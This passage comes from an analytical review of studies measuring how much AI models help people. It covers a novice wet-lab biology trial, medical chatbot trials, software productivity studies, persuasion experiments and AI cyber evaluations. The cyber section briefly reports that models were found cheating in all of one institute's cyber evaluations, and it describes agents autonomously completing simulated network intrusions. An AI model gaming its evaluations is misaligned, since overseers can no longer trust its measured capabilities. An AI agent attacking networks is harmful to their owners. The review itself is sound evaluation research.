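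The researchers gave participants the goal of each task but no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to find a procedure, work out which machines it needed, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff trained them in safety but not in laboratory technique. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models.

People in the control arm could search the web, read forums and watch videos. The network blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search results, which brought this arm close to a pre-AI baseline. Four of its 76 members later reported occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The 77 people in the other arm could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers, and got newer models as the companies released them.

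Two couriers collected the samples and passed them on under code names, so the scientists who assessed them did not know who had a model. Blinding is easier here than in a written trial, where writing style could hint at who used one. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, paid for part of the work and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The participants began with a warm-up task, measuring very small volumes of liquid. They then moved on to three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says this virus is generally simpler to make than influenza. The final task was measuring a quantity of RNA.

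| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
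| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the difference in growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of the others (P = 0.025). This result is somewhat uncertain because the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons, and because leaving out people who quit can bias a trial if the two groups quit for different reasons. Still, the models probably did help with growing cells, since similar numbers dropped out of each group and people with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

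### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to complete the core tasks. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the group with models would do so, and outside experts and forecasters also predicted a large gap. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Assembling DNA was far harder than expected. The pilot work suggested that 58.5% of people would manage it without a model, but only 18% did.

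With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. If the true completion rate without models is 6.6%, the measured difference between groups of 76 and 77 people has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is the typical amount that chance moves it up or down. The researchers used a one-sided test at the 5% level, looking only for a benefit from the models. To pass, the measured difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors, or about 9 points.

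If the true difference were exactly 9 points, the measured difference would fall below the threshold for significance about half the time by chance. For it to reach significance four times out of five, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 4.5 points, for a total of 13.5 points. The true completion rate with models would therefore have to be about 20%, three times the rate without them. The trial used an exact test suited to small numbers, which is slightly stricter and raises the required rate to about 22%. Five people in the control arm finished, so at least 13 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to be significant, but only four did.

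The researchers themselves calculated that if models had nearly doubled the true completion rate among novices, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. For an increase to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

The trial found no significant difference, but it can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The interval for the completion ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the low end, models would cut the number of people who finish by about three-quarters, perhaps by leading them to try approaches that don't work. At the high end, models would more than double it.

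Whether this result is reassuring depends on how large an effect someone was worried about. If models had made novices five times as likely to finish, which is Vaccaro and colleagues' example of an effect worth detecting, a third of the group would have finished and the trial would almost certainly have shown the effect. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly increase what novices could do in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that they did not double a novice's chance of finishing.

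### Evidence from partial progress

Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a statistical model. They assumed that language models have similar but not identical effects on each task, so that data from tasks with many successes could inform the estimates for tasks with few. They also allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the models help at all at 85.5%.

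The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that the effects are similar across tasks. For completing all three core tasks, the combined analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, although the group with models finished less often. The estimate is above 1 because the models seemed to help with other tasks, especially growing cells. Combining the tasks is reasonable if the poor result for assembling DNA was due to chance. But if the models were good at explaining how to look after cells and bad at choosing DNA, combining the tasks would overstate how much they helped with the whole sequence of tasks.

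The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. At 21 of the steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models. (In its summary, Active Site counts 16 out of 17.) The exception was the final step in assembling DNA. A larger share of the group with models produced at least one of the two required pieces (28.6% against 23.7%), but a slightly smaller share produced both without errors.

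The 22 steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead is counted repeatedly. Chance could therefore give one group the lead on 21 steps much more easily than if the steps were independent. How far people got in each task as a whole is a better measure. On that measure, the probability that models helped ranges from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This suggests that models help novices get started and make progress.

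Whether partial progress matters depends on how hard the remaining steps are. Someone who starts sooner and gets further might finish with another month of work, and a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks. But if the last step is much harder than the others, getting to it sooner adds little.

### Why people rated YouTube most helpful

Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day and made fewer web searches than the control group. Yet both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that video teaches some laboratory skills better than text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they're healthy. The ranking compares YouTube with each model separately, so it doesn't show that YouTube was more helpful than all the models combined.

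Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without models came to believe more strongly that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models were useful. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the work itself probably did not cause the change.

About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Each participant's total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

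It isn't clear that using the models more would have helped. Heavy users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the estimate is very uncertain, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Higher scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success. Earlier experience with language models or biology didn't predict it, though few participants had much experience with biology.

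The models were most useful for routine procedures, such as looking after cells, where people could ask for step-by-step instructions. They were much less useful for assembling DNA, which required the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials. People with models requested materials sooner than the control group, but did not get the right ones any sooner. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, who said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

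### Mistakes made before the manual work began

If wrong answers caused many of the failures, the trial is weaker evidence about novices' manual skills than it first seemed. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) concentrates on a part of the DNA task that needed no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. They could work out the answer from the sequences, so a text-based model should have been particularly useful here.

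In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) made both products, which suggested that most people failed at the manual work. But many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The new analysis counts what each person used in their last attempt.

| People with models | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
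|---|---|---|
| In the group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a correct choice | 21% | 41% |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, and 17 had a workable approach but failed to carry it out. The other 31, almost half, used a combination or method that could not have worked even if an expert had carried it out.

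The 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%". If the 31 people with an unworkable approach had been given a good one and had then succeeded as often as the 29 who chose the right pieces, about 25 of the 77 people with models would have completed the task, or 32%. If they had succeeded half as often, about 18 would have, or 24%. Both figures are well above the 16% who did, and above the 18% in the control arm.

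Those estimates show how much participants might have gained from better advice, but the models didn't cause every wrong choice. A participant might have ignored good advice or left out the sequences the model needed. Still, the transcripts show that the models frequently gave wrong advice, and the control arm did at least as well at this task without them. A novice who receives a confident wrong answer may also stop looking for the right one, in which case using the model does harm that using a search engine wouldn't.

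The reanalysis complicates the explanation that novices lacked tacit knowledge, because that lack can't explain a wrong choice made on a computer. It also helps explain the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly because they did well on written questions about assembling DNA, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse than 2026 models when prompts were badly written. Benchmark questions written by experts wouldn't reveal this weakness.

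### What 2026 models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in the transcripts. Because these models also handle poor prompts better, they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely to me for the DNA task, where many people failed because of a wrong choice. The improvement may not extend to much harder designs, since even GPT-6 Astra passed only 27% of its attempts at the planning tasks in BenchBench-Cloning.

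Transcripts can't show how large the gain would be. Once a newer model gives a different answer, the rest of the old conversation no longer applies, because the participant would have asked something else next. The participant might not have believed the better answer, or might have believed it and still spoiled the experiment. Transcripts also contain little about people who hardly used a model, and people today may use models more skilfully than the 2025 participants did.

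A new trial would also need a new control arm. Internet users may have better videos and guides by then, and random assignment makes the groups comparable only if they are in the same trial. Reusing the 2025 control arm would mix the effect of better models with the effects of every other difference between the two trials.

No trial of this kind with 2026 models appears to have been published. Active Site says it wants to repeat its trial as models and users improve, and to extend it to people with more training, such as PhD students.

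### Models working with skilled people

No published laboratory trial appears to compare trained biologists working with and without an AI model. This is a serious gap. Trained biologists may get more from a model because they can notice a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out the work, but they also have less to gain at the steps they already know how to do. A trial would show which of these matters more.

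OpenAI's December 2025 laboratory study gives some evidence about what a model can contribute when skilled people do the manual work. The model proposed changes to a procedure for cloning DNA, and people carried them out. The changes made the procedure more efficient, so the model's ideas worked on real materials. But the study compared one procedure with another, not scientists with and without a model, so it doesn't estimate uplift.

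The same month, according to Hindustan Times, two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. A demonstration like this doesn't show how much difference the help makes.

These studies are consistent with the novice trial, because skilled people are better able to test a suggestion and discard it if it fails. For the same reason, the trial's 1.42 is not a sound estimate for graduate students or professional biologists.

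### What such trials cost

METR, which evaluates AI systems, has published lessons from the 2025 trial, written by a researcher who helped run it. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark can be rerun on each new model, but it loses much of its value once models outscore the experts, which now often happens within months.

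The shortage of people able to run a trial may be a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on this one for more than a year, designing and testing the tasks, obtaining ethical approval, recruiting participants and keeping a laboratory running for eight weeks. METR expects later trials to take less time now that researchers have learned how to run them, but thinks they will still need a dedicated team.

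Detecting smaller effects would require a much larger trial. If 6.6% of people finish without a model, researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. At the same cost per person, the trial would cost more than $6 million, though the actual cost would probably be lower because, according to METR, most of the costs are fixed. Researchers could make an effect easier to detect by choosing a core sequence that more people can finish, but an easier sequence may be less like the dangerous work.

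METR also warns that a trial can understate a model's usefulness, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other companies may take months to build tools around it. Better training could reduce the first problem. A future trial could teach some participants to upload photographs and supply full sequences, and compare them with participants who have the same model but only basic training. The difference would show how much of the model's value the 2025 participants missed.

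Timing is harder to fix because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running. METR therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the faster tests that companies run on each model still predict what people can do. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to build.

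This arrangement leaves some risk between trials. METR thinks that may be tolerable for a closed model if misuse is unlikely in the meantime, because the company can tighten the safeguards when the results arrive. The arrangement wouldn't work for an open-weight model.

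## Trials in medicine, software and persuasion

Everyday lawful work is much easier to study than laboratory biology because researchers can recruit thousands of people, give them the real task or something close to it, and compare the results with the models' test scores. At least one such study found no benefit from AI. In the study with the largest benefit, a conversation with AI raised donations three times as much as one with a professional fundraiser.

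### Members of the public with medical questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

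The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

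The control arm had 1.76 times the odds of naming a condition correctly compared with the people who used models. If a third of the people with models succeeded, about 47% of the control arm did. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. The people with models therefore did no better on either task, even though the models could give most of the right answers.

Information was lost at two stages. The models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with about 95% when they received the whole scenario. Participants often left out symptoms, and in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. More was lost later, when about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their final answer.

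Choosing among the suggestions was hard, because only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. Participants' final lists were barely more accurate, at 39%. The models could also respond very differently to similar messages. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in almost the same way, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

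Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and found topics on which a model scored over 80% but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also had another model play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results on a scenario did not predict how often real people would name a relevant condition, and only weakly predicted how often they would choose the right course of action. A developer who tests a model on simulated novices to save time could therefore be badly misled.

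Experts using AI can also do worse than the AI alone, as novices usually did in the biology tests. The researchers cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model helped doctors only slightly with diagnosis. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

The trial took place in 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models, which may produce better questions and more consistent advice. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine being ill. Someone who was really ill might try harder, or might be too frightened to describe the symptoms clearly.

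### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

AI tools slowed experienced software developers down in a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, even though developers know their work and can run the code that a model writes. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

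METR began a second trial in August 2025, when the tools were better. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result was statistically significant.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

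Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. AI would save her 25% of her time overall. If she withholds from the trial three of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only 14%.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speedups between 5% and 25% in different contexts. One estimate, of 20%, used assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. Selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

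Time was also hard to measure because some developers worked on one task while an AI agent worked on another, and they couldn't easily say how long either had taken.

These difficulties will probably spread to uplift trials in other fields. As people get used to chatbots, fewer will agree to work without one, and those who do may be unusually indifferent to AI or unusually bad at using it. METR is considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would stop participants from withholding the tasks that suit AI best. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, but this might deter even more of those who rely on AI.

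### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks can also overstate how useful a model's work is. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a program marks each answer by running tests on the code. In early 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of these problems on their own.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written answers from five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted at the time, and approved only 68%. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

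Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. They would have rejected roughly half of the answers that passed the automated tests. Sometimes they objected to the code's style, but in other cases the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

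How much of this gap would remain for a malicious user depends on why the maintainers rejected the code. Code that was rejected for being untidy or hard for others to maintain could still be useful to a criminal, but the benchmark also counted as correct some code that didn't do its job, which would be useless to anyone.

### A company that doubled its output

Researchers can avoid the problem of reluctant volunteers by studying records of ordinary work. These records cover many more people and tasks than a trial, but METR (2026) warns that they usually have selection effects of their own. For example, people may start using AI just as their work changes for other reasons.

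*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of changes that a developer proposes to add to a project. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

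AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Still, someone could use the same company's records to claim a gain of 109% or 14%, depending on the method.

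The gain was about 12% when a developer first started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with further use. If practice caused that growth, a trial lasting a few hours or days would miss most of the benefit. But developers who produce more also end up using AI more, and the models were improving over the same months, so we can't tell from the records how much practice contributed.

The company's count of pull requests also doesn't reflect a change in how it checked them. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that figure might not capture slower damage.

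The researchers regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because the company they studied was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. With AI, developers' output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

### More code, but few more releases

A pull request is only one step towards usable software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier. This avoided comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI privately. Private AI use is also a problem in the control arms of biology trials.

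| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 in the table corresponds to the 180% rise in coding activity reported in summaries of the study. It isn't quite comparable with the 30% rise in releases. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software themselves. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

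The study also covered four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps had hardly any users, perhaps because they were poor or because people hadn't found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weights, output is

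Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code and H is the human effort, and the exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because the human effort hasn't changed. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the limit resembles the one for a chain of attack steps.

The study doesn't cover software that companies use only internally, and it measures quality only indirectly. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps at the start of a busy period, which could have skewed the results. The researchers found no such effect when they used the same method on coding tools without AI, but that doesn't rule it out completely.

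### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

AI persuasion had a large effect even on what people did with real money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with a model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

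People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters still lost after two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them.

The models' main advantage was how much they could write. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the coached debaters were as persuasive as the models. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

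Earlier research had found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, so a shift on a rating scale might not change what people do. In the last experiment, the researchers therefore gave each person a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

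This experiment measures what a campaign would gain by replacing its canvassers with AI. The canvassers might have done even better with a model's help, but the experiment doesn't measure that uplift.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also did not detect any effect of the earlier conversations on a new decision about donating. A campaign that wants votes in six months would lose most of the benefit to this fading, but it would matter less to a scammer, who needs the victim to stay convinced only until the money is sent.

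### What a consenting audience leaves untested

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Most would probably have ignored a long message from a stranger, and the opinion experiments required about 14 minutes of their attention. If one in 100 people contacted had such a conversation, and the immediate effect on that person was the full 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be about 0.13 points.

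Participants also had little reason to be suspicious, because a university ran the study and they were giving a well-known charity part of a bonus they had just received. Someone asked to send £1,000 of savings to an unfamiliar account might check the request with a relative or a bank. The experiments didn't test whether a model could overcome that caution, or whether it would do as well against a friend or doctor the person already trusted.

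### When test results carry over to real use

These studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't prove why the models improved the final outcome in some cases and not in others. One likely reason is who operated the model. The persuasion models' messages went directly to the people they were meant to influence, so nobody else had to understand them or pass them on. In the medical trial, a member of the public had to describe the problem to the model and choose among its suggestions. A test of the model alone should therefore be a better guide when the model will also do the real task alone.

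Expertise in a field does not reliably help people benefit from AI. Doctors and experienced developers have sometimes gained little from it or lost time by using it. Practice with the tools may matter more than knowledge of the field. In the company that He and colleagues studied, junior and senior engineers had similar gains, while people who used AI heavily gained more, although high productivity may partly explain their heavy use.

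How quickly errors show also seems important. A developer can find out within seconds that a program doesn't run, and ask the model to fix it. The people in the medical trial never learned during the task whether their answers were right. In laboratory biology, a mistake may take days to appear. But fast feedback is useful only if it checks the right thing. METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests.

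Finally, an effect is more likely to carry over if researchers measure something close to the actual goal. Donations are what a fundraiser wants, but lines of code are several steps away from a program that people use, and marks for a written attack plan are similarly far from a completed attack.

For all these reasons, we should expect test scores to be a poor guide to how well a novice will do with a chatbot in a laboratory. They should be a much better guide to how well an AI agent will do when it can run commands on a computer and see at once whether they worked.

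### From lawful users to malicious ones

Malicious users may get more or less from a model than the people in these studies did. A determined criminal could practise for months, whereas a volunteer has a short task and a small payment. METR's second trial probably missed some of the most enthusiastic AI users, and a malicious person who relies on AI may resemble them more than the developers who took part. But people planning a crime have to hide what they are doing, while developers can work openly and ask colleagues for help. The model may also refuse to help with a crime, which it had little reason to do in these lawful studies, or the company may close the user's account.

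Fraud can also be profitable when it fails with almost every target, whereas medical advice has to be right nearly every time. Suppose AI raised the share of targets who send money from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. In a trial with 500 people in each group, about one person would send money in the AI group and one or none in the other, so the trial couldn't detect the difference. Across a million targets, the same difference would mean 1,000 more victims.

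Someone attempting a single complicated attack can't rely on numbers in this way, so the average result among ordinary volunteers may matter less than what the few most capable people achieve. Researchers could learn more about those people by paying participants well for success, giving them months to practise and reporting the best results as well as the average.

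## Computer attacks: from simulated networks to real ones

An AI agent can carry out much of a computer attack by itself. It runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next, so the person who starts it doesn't have to understand its advice or do any laboratory work. Novices in biology lost much of a model's value at those two steps, so tests of the model alone should predict real-world results better for computer attacks than for biology.

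A person still has to choose a target, pay for computing power, and turn access to a network into money or secrets. The company that runs the model may block the request, and the target may have people and software watching for intruders. Tests of cyber ability have become much more realistic since 2023, but they cover little of this.

### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest practical tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Retrieving the flag normally proves that the break-in worked, whereas an expert marking a written attack plan can only judge whether it would work. The proof isn't perfect, because models can cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

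Models now solve most of these puzzles. In mid to late 2025, the security firms Irregular and Wiz gave three leading models ten web challenges based on real incidents, and the models solved nine, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

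Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, in a system known to have a weakness. Real intruders have to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

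In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

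A second range, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned against taking the earlier failure as evidence that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

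AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks, measured in expert working time, that models complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure the limit of its ability. The virology benchmarks have the same problem.

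### What the simulated networks lack

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and lack the defensive software that many real networks have. They also don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm, and they start it with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had gained access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

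The missing alarms could matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would then shut the attacker out. Only 19% (0.95³²) of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end, and a success rate of 6 in 10 would fall to about 1 in 9. With a 2% chance at each step, about half of those attacks would reach the end. These percentages are invented. A model that had to avoid alarms might also work more quietly than one that had no reason to, and a range without defenders may be fairly realistic for a small firm with no security staff.

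In July 2026, AISI described a test in which its engineers had several leading models look for security weaknesses in a copy of AISI's research platform. The copy had the same detection systems and defences as the live version. Every model found something worth fixing. This shows that the models' skills extend beyond networks built as exercises, but finding a weakness is only part of an intrusion.

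AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. Its ranges still lacked active defenders that July, and no post on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 announces results from a defended range. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article on trying out leading models in the government's own cyber defence, also cautions that synthetic tests give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

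### Measuring cost instead of success

A success rate also doesn't measure the resources an attack requires. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI will sharply reduce the resources needed for stages that used to take a lot of time or expertise. The Google DeepMind researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of ordinary incidents. From these they chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware.

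The researchers divided each type of attack into stages, from studying the target to stealing or damaging something. They used incident records and interviews with experts to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers. The next step is to test how much a model reduces the time, skill or effort needed at each bottleneck. The researchers compare this to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of groceries.

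Bottlenecks matter because savings elsewhere hardly change the total cost of an attack. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $70,000 for finding a way in and $5,000 for sorting the stolen files. A model that cuts the cost of finding a way in by 90% reduces the total to $37,000. Cutting the cost of sorting files by 90% reduces it only to $95,500.

Cost can also reveal a danger that a success rate hides. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and costs the attacker a further *f* when it fails, the expected cost of one success is (*c* + (1 − *p*)*f*) / *p*. Here is an invented comparison between a skilled team and a much less reliable AI agent:

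| | Skilled team | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $20,000 | $100 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 10% |
| Cost per success if failures cost nothing extra | $22,222 | $1,000 |
| Cost per success if each failure costs a further $5,000 | $22,778 | $46,000 |

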